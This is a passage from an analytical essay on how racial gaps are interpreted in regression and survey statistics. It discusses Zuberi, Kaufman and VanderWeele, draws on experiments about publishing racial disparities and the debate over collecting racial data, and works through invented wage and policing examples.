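2. Combine these wages in the proportions found among white workers, half of whom are at each level: ½ × $17 + ½ × $25 = $21. This is the average wage that Black workers would have with white workers' education.
3. Use the $21 to split the gap:

24 − 19 = (24 − 21) + (21 − 19)

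Equalising education would remove $2 of the $5 gap and leave $3, the same as the coefficient in the wage equation. The analyst imagines a change in the groups' education and uses race only to identify the groups, without asking what any worker would earn as a member of another race. Zuberi can therefore accept the calculation while denying that race is a cause.

The calculation also changes the meaning of the $2. Kaufman's careless reader thinks controlling for education excuses that part of the gap, but VanderWeele and Robinson interpret it as the part that a change in education could close. M. V. Ball asked for a comparison within the same class for a similar reason, because a smaller gap in death rates there would have pointed to living conditions.

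The main assumption is that nothing else confounds the relation between education and wages within each racial group. Worker 8, the only Black worker with four years of further education, earns $8 an hour more than the average of the other three. If half of that comes from family connections, education is worth only $4. Giving one more of the four Black workers four years of education, to match the white workers, would then raise the Black average by $1 instead of $2. The correct split would be $1 due to education and $4 remaining, but the regression would still give $2 and $3.

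In a talk also titled *On the Causal Interpretation of Race in Regressions*, VanderWeele applied the method to a long-running survey of young Americans. Researchers often measure wage gaps in logarithms. A gap of 0.41 on that scale means Black men earned about a third less than white men.

| Controls | Remaining gap in log wages | Share of the original gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of those below | 0.41 | None |
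| Family circumstances in childhood | 0.28 | 32% |
| Childhood circumstances and teenage test scores | 0.10 (could be chance) | 76% |

The economist Roland Fryer controlled for the test scores but not for the childhood circumstances, which removed 72 per cent of the wage gap. VanderWeele estimates that equalising the scores alone would remove 66 per cent. The two analyses differ more on health. In Fryer's, controlling for test scores made the gap in self-reported health disappear, whereas VanderWeele estimates that equalising the scores alone would remove only slightly more than half of it. VanderWeele's estimate is lower because childhood poverty can harm both a pupil's scores and their later health.

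These figures do not show why the scores differ or what the tests measure. A reader who takes test scores to measure inborn ability could see the table as support for *The Bell Curve*, while VanderWeele treats the scores as a measure of educational achievement that schools and families can influence.

The method can still help a government choose what to try first. In another survey, VanderWeele compared people with similar childhoods and estimated that equalising teenagers' verbal test scores would remove about 32 per cent of the remaining income gap. Equalising years of education would remove about 8 per cent, though that result could be due to chance. This suggests that what pupils learn may matter more than how long they stay in school. VanderWeele cautions that no real policy will match what the survey measures, and that governments can find out whether the estimates are reasonable only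 by trying a policy.

The ambulance study is harder to interpret in this way. Its figure of 1.30 would be the disparity left if Black and white patients had the same distributions of age, sex, weight, location and drug use. No policy could achieve this, because a government can expand drug treatment but can't equalise the age or sex of people in crisis. A separate calculation for drug use would be more useful to policymakers than one figure adjusted for all these factors.

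### People whom the police never stopped

Researchers can also control for a variable without adding it to an equation, by using data that include only some people. Police stop records leave out people whom officers saw but did not stop, so an analyst has to find a comparison group elsewhere.

*Evidence for Police Discrimination*, a philosophical article, takes an example from the sociologists Neil and Winship in which police stop 10,000 Black people and 5,000 white people. If there are 15,000 Black and 10,000 white offenders, the number of stops per offender is a third higher for Black people, which looks like discrimination. But suppose the police stop people only in public places, which 40,000 Black people and 20,000 white people use. The police have then stopped a quarter of each group, and the difference disappears.

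The second benchmark isn't necessarily fairer. People with cramped homes and no garden may spend more time in the street, so controlling for the use of public space can hide an effect of unequal housing. The benchmark does help show whether officers choose differently among the people they see, but equal rates would not prove equal treatment if the two groups behaved differently in public.

Studying what happens after a stop raises another problem. According to Scientific American, Fryer found that police shot equal shares of the white, Black and Hispanic people they had stopped. The political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo replied that such a comparison can mislead if officers discriminate in deciding whom to stop.

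In an invented city, officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, and 100 people in each group give them a serious reason for a stop. The officers stop all 200, and they also stop 400 Black people and 100 white people for minor reasons.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 20 (20%) | 30 (30%) |
| Stops for minor reasons | 100 | 400 |
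| Uses of force in those stops | 4 (4%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| All stops | 200 | 500 |
| Uses of force in all stops | 24 (12%) | 60 (12%) |

Overall, officers use force in the same share of stops of Black and white people, although they use it more often against Black people in both kinds of stop. Black people's many minor stops, which rarely end in force, lower their overall rate. Of the people officers saw, 60 Black people and 24 white people experienced force.

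A reliable record of the reasons for each stop would solve part of the problem with Fryer's comparison. In this city, an analyst who knew which stops were serious could compare 30 per cent with 20 per cent and find the bias. But if officers find Black people more suspicious because of their race, controlling for "suspicious behaviour" removes part of the bias under study. Even a complete record of the stops could not recover the comparison of 60 with 24, because the people who walked past without being stopped are not in the data.

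Selection can also create a racial difference that does not exist in the wider population. In *Statistics, Adjusted Statistics, and Maladjusted Statistics* (2017), Kaufman imagines a Harvard that favours white people and people with strong academic records. About 62 per cent of each racial group have strong records, but among admitted students the figures are 80 per cent for Black students (20 of 25) and 69 per cent for white students (44 of 64). The gap arises because Harvard held Black people to a higher standard, but someone who studied only its students might conclude that Black people are academically stronger. Kaufman writes in a footnote that the white students have higher odds of a strong record, but the counts given there show the reverse.

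### Where Kaufman and Zuberi differ

Kaufman and Zuberi both argue that the interpretation of accurate data can mislead people. Kaufman writes that the adjustments "are statistical, but their motivations are ethical", and that analysts often don't notice the ethical choice. *Considerations for Use of Racial/Ethnic Classification in Etiologic Research* (Kaufman and Cooper, 2001) also sets out logical and practical problems with using race to explain disease, which are close to Zuberi's complaint about the race coefficient.

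Their criticism is narrower than Zuberi's. Replying to a commentary on that article, Kaufman and Cooper said they had sought "merely to evaluate the technical limitations" of common methods. Kaufman calls adjustment a powerful and useful tool, and objects when readers mistake the imaginary world it describes for the real one. A researcher can accept this criticism without accepting any of Zuberi's claims about eugenics.

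Kaufman is also more willing to speak of race as a possible cause. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, which Kaufman co-wrote, says that an effect of race is easier to conceive of when race stands for an experience of discrimination. Its examples include experiments in which doctors assess fictitious patients of different races.

Kaufman and Zuberi also differ over how to correct the error. Kaufman wants readers to see the raw gap beside the adjusted one. That would have helped readers of the ambulance study, but raw gaps have also been misused. Francis Amasa Walker took the relative decline of the Black population as a sign of inferiority without running a regression. A newspaper could print the full 90 per cent and still explain it by what Black patients are like. Zuberi's objection would apply to that explanation as much as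 to one based on the adjusted 30 per cent.

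## Whether collecting and publishing racial statistics does harm

Zuberi expects many readers who see an accurate racial gap in a newspaper to explain it badly, so even well-meaning scholars can do harm with such figures. If someone publishes a gap without its causes, these readers would attribute it to something about the group, such as laziness or a tendency to crime. They would then be less willing to support a remedy because they believe the group is responsible.

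Psychologists have tested parts of this path, mostly on white Americans and mostly by deciding at random who sees which figures.

### Prison figures and support for harsh laws

Hetey and Eberhardt (2014), in *Racial Disparities in Incarceration*, ran the best-known of these experiments. At a train station near San Francisco, 62 white voters watched a 40-second video of 80 mug shots. For some, 25 per cent of the faces were Black, roughly the share in California's prisons. For the others it was 45 per cent, the share among inmates sentenced under the state's three-strikes law. Under that law, a third offence as small as stealing loose change could lead to a life sentence. An experimenter then offered everyone a real petition to soften the law.

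Of the 29 voters who had seen fewer Black faces, 15 signed (52 per cent). Of the 33 who had seen more, 9 signed (27 per cent), although both groups thought the law was too harsh to about the same degree. The difference is only just statistically significant by the usual test, and would not have been if one fewer person in the first group had signed. Californians approved the amendment that November, according to Mother Jones' *Whites Favor Harsh Sentencing Policies After Seeing Images of Black Prisoners*.

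The second experiment gives stronger evidence. Hetey and Eberhardt told some of 164 white New Yorkers that the prison population was 40 per cent Black and the others that it was 60 per cent Black. They then asked about stop-and-frisk, a police programme of stopping and searching people in the street. Of those given the lower figure, 33 per cent said they would have signed a petition to end the programme, compared with 12 per cent of those given the higher figure. Those given the higher figure also worried slightly more about crime. Hetey and Eberhardt infer a vicious cycle, in which harsh policies produce disparities and seeing them increases support for harsh policies.

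Neither experiment tested the whole path. Every participant saw either a large disparity or a larger one, so the results do not show what happens when a government publishes nothing. The researchers also did not ask participants why they thought so many prisoners were Black. The second experiment did measure worry about crime, which seems to explain only a small part of the effect.

The experiments also give a reason to publish racial statistics. In a pilot study, people guessed that 57 per cent of American inmates were Black, when the true figure was nearly 40 per cent. If believing that the share is higher makes people more punitive, publishing the correct figure should make them less punitive.

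### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Structurally unjust* (Rucker and colleagues, 2024), three further experiments with white Americans produced three different results.

| Participants | What the researchers compared | Support for harsh policies |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | 60 per cent of prisoners are Black, or 40 per cent | No detectable difference |
| 245 | 40 per cent, or no racial figure | Higher among those who saw the figure |
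| 873 | 40 per cent beside the Black share of the population (13 per cent), or no racial figure | Lower among those who saw the figures |

None of the three changed how much participants worried about crime. The second and third address whether publishing a figure is worse than publishing none, a question Hetey and Eberhardt left open, but their results conflict.

The population share might explain the conflict. Someone who reads only that 40 per cent of prisoners are Black may take this as a fact about who commits crime, whereas someone who also reads that 13 per cent of the population is Black can see how disproportionate the prison figure is. But the third experiment also had a larger sample and asked about more policies, so researchers would have to vary the population share alone to test this explanation. The second and third experiments also excluded people who misremembered whether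 they had seen racial figures, and excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

A related finding about the death penalty has not held up. Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz reported in 2007 that white Americans supported it more after being told it was racially unfair. *Revisiting white backlash* reports an exact replication that found no such rise among nearly three times as many people. Adding details of a specific Black defendant made no difference. White opinion may have changed since the original study, or the effect may never have been robust.

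Population counts also seem to do less harm than psychologists once thought. *White Americans do not feel threatened by demographic change, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes a large experiment in which researchers told white Americans that they would cease to be the majority. This news had little effect on their policy preferences or their feelings towards racial groups. The experiment tested the effect of information about the size of groups, not the gaps between them, but sizes are the main racial figures that a census produces.

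### The causes that readers supply

Sommet and Payne (2025) provide direct evidence on the second step in *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans*. They analysed 4,297 white Americans' answers to a national survey question about why Black Americans have worse jobs, income and housing. Respondents could agree with more than one explanation.

| Explanation | Share who agreed |
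|---|---|
| Black Americans lack the chance for education | 46.9% |
| Black Americans lack motivation or willpower | 46.7% |
| Discrimination | 32.9% |
| Black Americans have less inborn ability to learn | 8.0% |

Few respondents held the eugenicists' view, but blaming a supposed lack of willpower also places the cause in the group. The odds that a white resident blamed a lack of motivation were 13 per cent higher in counties where the Black poverty rate was about nine percentage points higher. In an experiment with 1,036 white Americans, exposure to Black poverty also led participants to blame Black Americans more.

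Sommet and Payne did not find the third step. White people who blamed motivation were less supportive of policies to reduce racial inequality, as Zuberi would expect, but overall support for those policies was almost the same in counties with high and low Black poverty. The findings support the claim that visible inequality encourages blame, but not the claim that it reduces support for remedies. Living near poverty also differs from reading a statistic about it.

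The design of a chart can also affect how much readers blame the people it shows. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) compares two ways of drawing differences between groups. One used confidence intervals, short bars that show how precisely the researchers know each average. The other used prediction intervals, longer bars that show where most individuals fall. Readers who saw prediction intervals agreed less with explanations that blamed the people shown, probably because the short bars made each group look more uniform than it was. In the invented wage table, the averages of $24 and $19 don't show that worker 8, who is Black, earns more than two of the four white workers.

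### Whether an explanation helps

If the harm comes from readers guessing at causes, telling them the causes should reduce it. Skinner-Dorkenoo, Sarmal and colleagues (2022), in *Highlighting COVID-19 racial disparities can reduce support for safety precautions*, tested this in autumn 2020. They randomly assigned 1,505 white Americans to read one of three articles about the pandemic. One did not mention race, and another reported that the disease was affecting racial minorities more severely. The third added that existing inequalities had left minorities with poorer access to health care, more chronic illness and less trust in medicine.

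| Average response | No mention of race | Disparity alone | Disparity with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for precautions (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.15 | 4.05 |
| Fear of COVID-19 (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.77 | 2.66 |
| Empathy for vulnerable people (1 to 7) | 5.88 | 5.92 | 5.77 |

Both articles about race lowered support for precautions such as masks. Including the explanation did not prevent this, and the article with the explanation was the only one that also lowered fear and empathy. The differences were small, and average support stayed above 4 out of 5 in every group.

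The analysis probably exaggerates the harm from the explanation, because it contains the kind of error Kaufman warns about. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues controlled for how much each participant knew about the social causes of the disparity, but they measured this after people had read the articles, and the explanation had raised that knowledge by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. Knowledge was therefore a mediator, and controlling for it removed from the estimate any good the article did by informing people. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, each extra point of knowledge was associated with 0.30 points more support for precautions. At that rate, the gain in knowledge would offset about 0.08 points (0.25 × 0.30) of the 0.24-point drop in support. It would offset about half of the drop in fear.

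Any remaining harm need not involve blame. A white reader could accept that unequal health care caused the disparity and still conclude that the virus was mainly a danger to other people. Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the disparity look permanent, and so made white readers feel safer. Zuberi's remedy would not prevent this, because such a reader has interpreted the statistic correctly.

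Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Does highlighting COVID-19 disparities reduce or increase vaccine intentions?* summarises an experiment by Harell and Lieberman in which news of racial gaps in COVID-19 deaths lowered support for public health measures among white people with racially biased views and raised it among those with less bias.

More recent evidence is more favourable to explaining the causes of racial inequality. Burns, Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Framing Intergroup Inequality as Structural Improves White American Support for Equity-Enhancing Policy*, asked white Americans about policies such as guaranteed jobs. In the first experiment, with 873 people, average support on a seven-point scale was 4.38 after an article about racial inequality and its causes, 4.11 after one about the country's racial make-up, and 4.59 after one about class inequality. The difference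 between the first two is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because the article on racial make-up did not report a racial gap. The second experiment, with 756 people, used videos that presented inequality with or without its structural causes. The separate results were uneven, but when Burns and colleagues combined the two experiments, explaining racial inequality increased support for the policies.

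History lessons may also fail to change people's beliefs about present inequality. *Disrupting Beliefs in Racial Progress*, by Onyeador, Daumeyer and colleagues, reports two studies in which reminders of persistent racism changed people's views of how equal Black and white Americans had been in the past, but not of how equal they are now.

Together these experiments show that racial figures can make some white readers less supportive of a remedy, but not that this usually happens. They also measure opinions only minutes after people read something, which falls far short of showing that statistics reproduce inequality.

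### The case for ending collection

In October 2003 Californians voted on Proposition 54, which would have stopped state and local agencies from classifying people by race in most of their work, with exceptions for purposes such as medical research. Its chief promoter was Ward Connerly, a businessman and university regent who had earlier campaigned against affirmative action. About 64 per cent of voters rejected it. The Census Bureau's current proposal to drop race from the 2030 form is similar but covers only one questionnaire.

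The case for such measures does not depend on the experiments. Asking for race on a form implies to the person filling it in that race is a normal way to sort people. A worse government can also misuse the answers. In 1942 the Census Bureau supplied local counts of Japanese Americans to the officials organising their removal to camps. A government without a race variable could not have done this so easily. Even Zuberi accepts the scientific case for eventually phasing the data out.

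The experiments concern what people read, so if they support any policy, it is to publicise racial gaps less often. An agency could still collect racial data to enforce the law. The participants were also nearly all white, and a policy based on their reactions would ignore Black Americans who may want the figures as evidence in a lawsuit or a campaign.

### What goes unseen without a race variable

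The American Sociological Association's *The Importance of Collecting Data and Doing Social Scientific Research on Race* (2003), published before the Californian vote, opposed proposals of this kind. It argued that people would go on sorting one another by race whether or not the government kept records, and that refusing to measure the consequences would at best "preserve the status quo".

One of its examples is a cut in government jobs. Many Black Americans had found work in the civil service, so a cut that ignored race could still put a disproportionate number of them out of work. This could happen without any manager treating people differently because of race, so an experiment with names on job applications would not detect it, but the race variable reveals the pattern. Overly broad racial categories can also hide patterns. Asian and Pacific Islander babies had the lowest death rate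 of any broad racial group, yet the rate for Native Hawaiians was nearly three times that for Japanese Americans.

The association also points to France, where officials seldom record race because the law restricts it. Official surveys rely mainly on nationality and on where people and their parents were born. A Black Frenchwoman whose grandparents came from Senegal, but whose parents were born in Paris, therefore looks the same in the data as a white neighbour. In a 1988 survey of 12 European countries, France ranked second, after Belgium, for racial prejudice.

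The ranking shows that prejudice can be widespread without official racial statistics, but not whether France would have had more or less of it with them. The American Sociological Association also cites French research that found racial discrimination, so researchers can still detect some of it without official figures. For example, they can send employers matched applications under different names. But they cannot easily work out how many fewer Black French people have jobs, or how much earlier they die.

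Brazil offers a better comparison, because the same country stopped collecting racial data and then started again. Its military government left race out of the 1970 census, claiming that it was not a meaningful category. When the question returned in 1980, the answers showed that people with darker skin had lower social and economic status. The association concludes that the missing data reduced public discussion of race without substantially reducing inequality. However, censorship may have caused much of the drop in discussion, and without racial data for 1970, nobody can use the census to measure how inequality changed between 1970 and 1980.

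### Carrying on as before, or changing the interpretation

An official who wants to keep the present system can point out that much of American law depends on it. In a Penn Today essay on the 2000 census, Zuberi lists uses such as drawing legislative districts and monitoring compliance with civil rights laws. Keeping the questions the same also lets researchers compare one decade with the next. A statistical office that only counts does not have to adopt a theory of race. If it published explanations with its figures, a later government could replace them with its own.

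The American Sociological Association warns researchers against encouraging the popular belief that race is biological, which brings it close to Zuberi. They differ on whether race is a cause. The association wants research to establish "what social forces, including race, contribute to disparate outcomes", but Zuberi would not count race as a social force. Its members could reply that by "race" they mean racial classification, which would leave little difference between the two positions.

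Zuberi would keep racial data but change how people interpret them, and he calls whether to collect them "a political question". He argues that people have already used racial statistics for justice, to the benefit of "both science and racialised populations". But he sometimes wants the numbers changed too. In the census essay he approves of the Bureau's decision to collect racial data, but complains that it published the results without correcting for the people it had missed, mostly people of colour in cities. The government distributes billions of dollars on the basis of these counts, so an undercounted neighbourhood loses money however carefully anyone interprets the figure.

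Zuberi's policy keeps the evidence that would disappear under Proposition 54, and it does not require a statistical office to tell the public what to think, because he mainly asks researchers to change how they write. The experiments are only weak evidence that better explanations will persuade white voters. But an analyst who stops misreading a coefficient corrects a mistake even if no voter changes their mind.

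## What Zuberi and later researchers would do instead

Zuberi corrected one misreading of race in detail during a dispute about birth weight. Black American babies weigh less on average than white ones, and in 1995 James Cramer found that social and economic factors did not fully explain the difference. Edwin van den Oord and David Rowe took the unexplained part as a reason to study genes. They treated races as groups with different genes, and modelled birth weight as the product of heredity, surroundings that siblings share, and surroundings particular to one pregnancy. They had measured none of the three directly, and their only information on race was what each mother had reported in a survey.

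In *One Step Back in Understanding Racial Differences in Birth Weight*, Zuberi (2001) replied that those answers reflected a social classification based on skin colour and did not measure genes. He added that the results contradicted the theory. Van den Oord and Rowe had concluded that the gap probably came from shared surroundings rather than the babies' genes, yet they went on to discuss the mothers' genes. This second criticism is a little unfair, because a mother's body is part of the surroundings her children share, so her genes could matter even if her children's do not. But the study hadn't measured the mothers' genes either, so Zuberi's first objection still applies.

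### Zuberi's proposals

Zuberi would keep collecting racial data as long as racial stratification lasts. The National Research Council also considers the data necessary, despite the problems of measuring race.

Zuberi would use the data to describe stratification, not to draw conclusions about how races behave. For example, in 2000 about 14.1 of every 1,000 Black American infants died, compared with 5.7 of every 1,000 white infants. These figures describe one country in one year, whereas "Black mothers are more likely to lose a child" sounds like a fact about Black mothers anywhere. Zuberi's rule still allows ordinary statistics. He praises Cramer, who used "standard regression equations" but defined race as social, for bringing researchers closer to an explanation.

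Researchers should also measure whatever race was standing in for. For example, they should test for a gene if they suspect one, or ask about people's finances if they suspect poverty. Guidelines for health research now give similar advice. *A systematic review of guidelines for the use of race* (2022) found 40 recommendations about statistical methods, roughly a tenth of those it collected. Many of these were to account for factors such as racism, education and place of residence.

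Practice has been slower to change. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* examined 836 studies that the *American Journal of Epidemiology* published from 2013 to 2016. Researchers controlled for race, socioeconomic position or both in 62 per cent of them, but explained why in only about a third of those. Over the period, the share of studies with these controls rose from 52 to 82 per cent, while the share with a stated reason fell from 39 to 22 per cent.

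Zuberi also distinguishes a *causal theory*, which describes the process by which something produces its results, from a *causal effect*, which is the size of one result. For smoking, the theory includes how chemicals in smoke damage the lungs, and one effect is the increase in a smoker's risk of cancer. A regression can estimate an effect but doesn't supply the theory. Zuberi thinks theory matters more when researchers cannot run an experiment. If their estimate conflicts with a theory that has good support elsewhere, they may reasonably doubt the estimate.

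This advice is sound but easy to abuse. Frederick Hoffman's readers also thought they had a well-supported theory, and they used it to dismiss M. V. Ball's figures. A theory justifies dismissing conflicting figures only if researchers have checked its other predictions.

Finally, Zuberi wants researchers to describe their results differently. In the abstract of the 2000 article, he proposes "a new language" for things that the current one "handles inadequately". He and Bonilla-Silva later wrote that models presenting race as a cause are "really statements of association". An analyst who follows them would write that wages are associated with racial classification instead of using the phrase "the effect of being Black".

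### Why society has to change before the data

Zuberi argues in *Thicker Than Blood* that statistical analysis "can and must be deracialized". He also says that society must be deracialised before the data can be. These claims are compatible because researchers can change their analysis today by no longer treating race as a cause, even though the race variable in their data will keep recording a racial ranking for as long as society has one.

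Suppose a bank lends less readily to Black applicants. Fewer of them buy homes, and the next survey records a racial gap in home ownership. Deleting the race variable would hide the gap without closing it, and describing the gap more carefully wouldn't close it either. Race will stop predicting home ownership only after the bank and everyone else contributing to the gap stop doing so and the effects wear off.

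Those consequences could last for generations, because families pass houses on to their children. Zuberi could mean that officials may stop collecting racial data once institutions treat people equally, or only once the inherited gaps have closed. He sets no test in the newspaper essay, but he objects that ending collection now would let people ignore "the legacy and reality" of discrimination. A legacy can outlast the conduct that created it, so the second reading fits his argument better.

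### One wage study rewritten

An ordinary study of the eight invented workers would report that being Black reduces wages by $3 an hour. To follow Zuberi's rules, the analyst needs a theory and more data. Suppose the theory is that local property taxes pay for schools, segregated housing leaves Black children in poorer districts, and employers pay more to people from better schools. The analyst then finds that workers 2 and 4, both white, went to well-funded schools and the other six did not.

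| | Ordinary study | Rewritten study |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the effect of race on wages? | How do schools and employers in this labour market produce lower wages for Black workers? |
| Race variable | A trait that may affect pay | Workers' own answers, used to identify the groups |
| Other variables | Years of education | Years of education and school funding |
| Model | wage = 20 − 3 × (Black) + 2 × (years) | wage = 19 − 2 × (Black) + 2 × (years) + 2 × (well-funded school) |
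| Conclusion | "Being Black reduces wages by $3 an hour, controlling for education." | "Black workers earn $5 an hour less than white workers. Differences in years of education account for $2 of this and differences in school funding for $1. These data do not show what produces the other $2." |

The analyst gets the $1 by multiplying the $2 associated with attending a well-funded school by one half, the share of white workers who attended one. No Black worker did, so the analyst has to assume that such a school would have raised Black workers' pay by the same $2. The analyst can also check the theory among white workers. If funding matters, those from poorly funded schools should earn less too, and workers 1 and 3 do earn $2 less than workers 2 and 4 with the same years of education.

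To investigate the remaining $2, the analyst would need information about employers, such as their pay scales or how they respond to applications under different names. Calling this amount "discrimination" or "the effect of race" would be premature without that information.

Most of the improvement comes from measuring school funding, which changed the race coefficient from −3 to −2. The new wording changed none of the numbers, but it stops the reader from treating $2 of the gap as settled just because the analyst controlled for education, and it gives a school board and an employer something they could change.

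### Laws and maps in place of race

*Examining racism in health services research* argues that researchers who use racial categories should name racism as the thing they are trying to measure. One way to measure it is to study the effects of a law. Until the mid-1960s, some American states had Jim Crow laws, which required or permitted racial segregation. In *The Unique Impact of Abolition of Jim Crow Laws on Reducing Inequities in Infant Death Rates* (2013), the epidemiologist Nancy Krieger and colleagues compared the death rate of Black infants in those states with the rate elsewhere in the country. From 1960 to 1964, it was 19 per cent higher in the Jim Crow states. By the early 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act had overturned the laws, the two rates were about the same.

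Everyone in this comparison is Black, so nobody can attribute the difference to race. A law also counts as a cause even by Holland's strict rule, because a legislature can repeal it. The main weakness is that the federal health programmes Medicare and Medicaid began in the same years, and hospitals had to desegregate to receive Medicare money. The end of the laws may therefore explain only part of the difference.

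Comparing Black and white infants would have answered a different question, and the answer would have depended on whether the gap was measured as a difference or a ratio. Between 1950 and 2000, the national death rate fell from 43.9 to 14.1 per 1,000 for Black infants and from 26.8 to 5.7 for white infants. The difference halved, from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 to 8.4, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from 1.6 to 2.5.

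Housing researchers often use maps that a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, drew in the 1930s. The agency marked in red the neighbourhoods it considered riskiest for lenders, and many Black families lived in them. Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder compared neighbourhoods on either side of the maps' boundaries in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (2021). They concluded that the maps lowered home ownership and house values in later decades and increased segregation.

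But a red area on the map may itself be a proxy. Price Fishback and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that another agency, the Federal Housing Administration, was already refusing to insure mortgages in the neighbourhoods where most Black city dwellers lived. It had its own methods, and the maps barely changed its behaviour. The Loan Corporation lent widely in such neighbourhoods. If this is right, a study that uses the maps to measure redlining may attribute one agency's conduct to another.

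### When measures of segregation disagree

Even a well-defined measure can conflict with another measure of apparently the same thing. *White Logic, White Methods* includes a critical review of segregation indices by Brent Berry. The two best-known indices are

dissimilarity = ½ × Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

isolation = Σ (bᵢ/B) × (bᵢ/tᵢ)

bᵢ, wᵢ and tᵢ are the numbers of Black, white and all residents in neighbourhood i, B and W are the city's Black and white totals, and Σ is the sum over all neighbourhoods. Dissimilarity is the share of Black residents who would have to move to be spread across neighbourhoods in the same proportions as white residents. Isolation is the Black share of the average Black resident's neighbourhood. The example uses two invented cities of 10,000 people, each with two neighbourhoods.

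| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 900 Black, 1,800 white | 3,500 Black, 1,500 white |
| Second neighbourhood | 100 Black, 7,200 white | 1,500 Black, 3,500 white |
| Dissimilarity | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Isolation | 0.30 | 0.58 |

City A is more segregated by the first index and City B by the second. If Black residents were healthier in one of the cities, a researcher could report that segregation was associated with better or worse health, depending on the index.

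Critics can fairly say that these measures are proxies too, and that replacing "race" with "structural racism" exchanges one vague variable for another. This is a good reason not to combine several indices into one score and call it racism, but a weaker objection to each index on its own. If the theory is that Black neighbourhoods get worse hospitals, isolation is the better choice because it describes the neighbourhood where the average Black resident lives. Measuring the hospitals themselves would be better still. If a proxy for a named process is wrong, other researchers can discover the error, as Fishback and colleagues did with the maps.

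### Stratification economics

Stratification economists follow an approach like Zuberi's second proposal, although they developed it separately. Logan credits the approach to William Darity, Darrick Hamilton, James Stewart and others. They attribute racial gaps to conflict between groups over resources, and start by assuming that the gaps result at least partly from policies that took race into account. On this view, an economist who finds that Black workers went to worse schools still has to explain who decided how to fund the schools.

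Wealth is their best example. In *Umbrellas Don't Make It Rain* (2015), Hamilton, Darity and colleagues reported that Black families headed by a college graduate had about a third less wealth than white families headed by someone who had not finished high school. If education explained the racial wealth gap, the Black graduates' families should have been much wealthier. Inheritance explains the pattern better, because earlier generations of Black families had less property to pass on.

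One could object that these economists assume what they should prove. The history of slavery and segregation makes the assumption reasonable for American wealth in general, but it doesn't show how much of a given gap comes from policy. The assumption can also discourage economists from looking for other causes, such as differences in age or where people live. Logan notes, for example, that Asian Americans may look wealthier if they are concentrated in places with expensive housing. Stratification economists can answer by naming a policy and estimating its effect, as researchers have tried to do with redlining.

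### QuantCrit

*QuantCrit* is the use of critical race theory in quantitative research, mainly on education. Critical race theory began among American legal scholars in the 1980s and treats racism as a normal part of how institutions work. *How to “QuantCrit”*, a working paper, lists the approach's five principles:

1. Racism is central to society.
2. Numbers are not neutral.
3. Racial categories are not natural.
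4. Data cannot speak for themselves, so researchers need the insight of people who experience racism.
5. Research should serve social justice.

Castillo and Strunk (2025), in *How to QuantCrit*, gave the approach its first book-length treatment.

QuantCrit researchers often split up broad categories. British universities commonly compare white students with a single group called BAME, for "Black, Asian and minority ethnic". Ugiagbe-Green and Ernsting (2022), in *The wicked problem of B(A)ME degree award gaps and systemic racism*, cite an official gap of 9.9 percentage points between the two groups in the share of students who receive a good degree. The gap between white and Black students was 18.3 points, so a university that tracked only the BAME figure could miss how much larger the gap is for Black students.

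*Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025) does something similar with the category "Asian" among American physics students. Its method, MAIHDA, estimates results for many small groups at once and pulls the least certain estimates towards the average, so a group of five students is less likely to produce an extreme estimate.

*The Racial Disparity Politics of Biomedical Research* warns that researchers who split racial categories into finer ones may attribute a biological heritage or a fixed culture to the new categories. The category "Asian" hides the fact that about a quarter of Hmong Americans live in poverty, but the category "Hmong" doesn't explain it either. Most of their families came from Laos, under very different political circumstances from those of other Asian immigrants. A researcher who thinks this history matters should record when and how each family arrived.

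Ugiagbe-Green and Ernsting are less convincing about the gap that remains after adjustment. Analysts have controlled for students' earlier grades, subject, age and social background, and still find a gap between white students and others. Ugiagbe-Green and Ernsting call this unexplained gap evidence of systemic racism, but its size depends on what the analyst measured. In the rewritten wage study, the unexplained gap fell from $3 to $2 when the analyst added school funding, although no employer had treated anyone better. Racism may also account for some of the explained part, for example if unequal schools lowered Black students' earlier grades. Given what historians know, racism is a more plausible cause of the unexplained gap than race, which was Hoffman's explanation, but Ugiagbe-Green and Ernsting make the same inference he did from an unexplained gap to a particular cause.

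They have a partial reply, because they don't want universities to rely on regression alone. They also recommend interviewing students about how universities treat them. Interviews cannot show how much of an 18-point gap comes from biased marking, but they can give a university reason to investigate its marking. The university could then have the same essays marked with and without names.

Ugiagbe-Green and Ernsting also write that data on these gaps should *not* be deracialised, by which they mean that analysts should keep race at the centre of their interpretation. Zuberi wants that too, and they agree with him that race does not cause the gap. Their statement sounds like a rejection of Zuberi because many readers will take his word "deracialise" to mean removing race altogether.

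### Whether the proposals change any results

Some proposed reforms change only how a result looks. Analysts usually code white people as 0 and report how far everyone else departs from them. *Enhancing Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Quantitative Studies* objects that this makes white people the standard for comparison and leaves whiteness itself unexamined. *Regression with race-modifiers* suggests measuring each group from the average of the whole population instead. For the eight workers, the original equation would become

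wage = 18.50 + 1.50 × (white) − 1.50 × (Black) + 2 × (years)

The equation predicts the same wage for every worker as before, and the gap is still $3.

The coding matters more if education pays off differently for each group. Suppose worker 8 earned $21 instead of $25. Each year of education would then go with $2 more for white workers but only $1 more for Black workers. Under the usual coding, the line for education shows "2", and a separate line subtracts 1 for Black workers. Someone who reads only the first line will think the figure for white workers applies to everyone. Under the new coding, the first line shows "1.50", and further lines add 0.50 for white workers and subtract 0.50 for Black workers.

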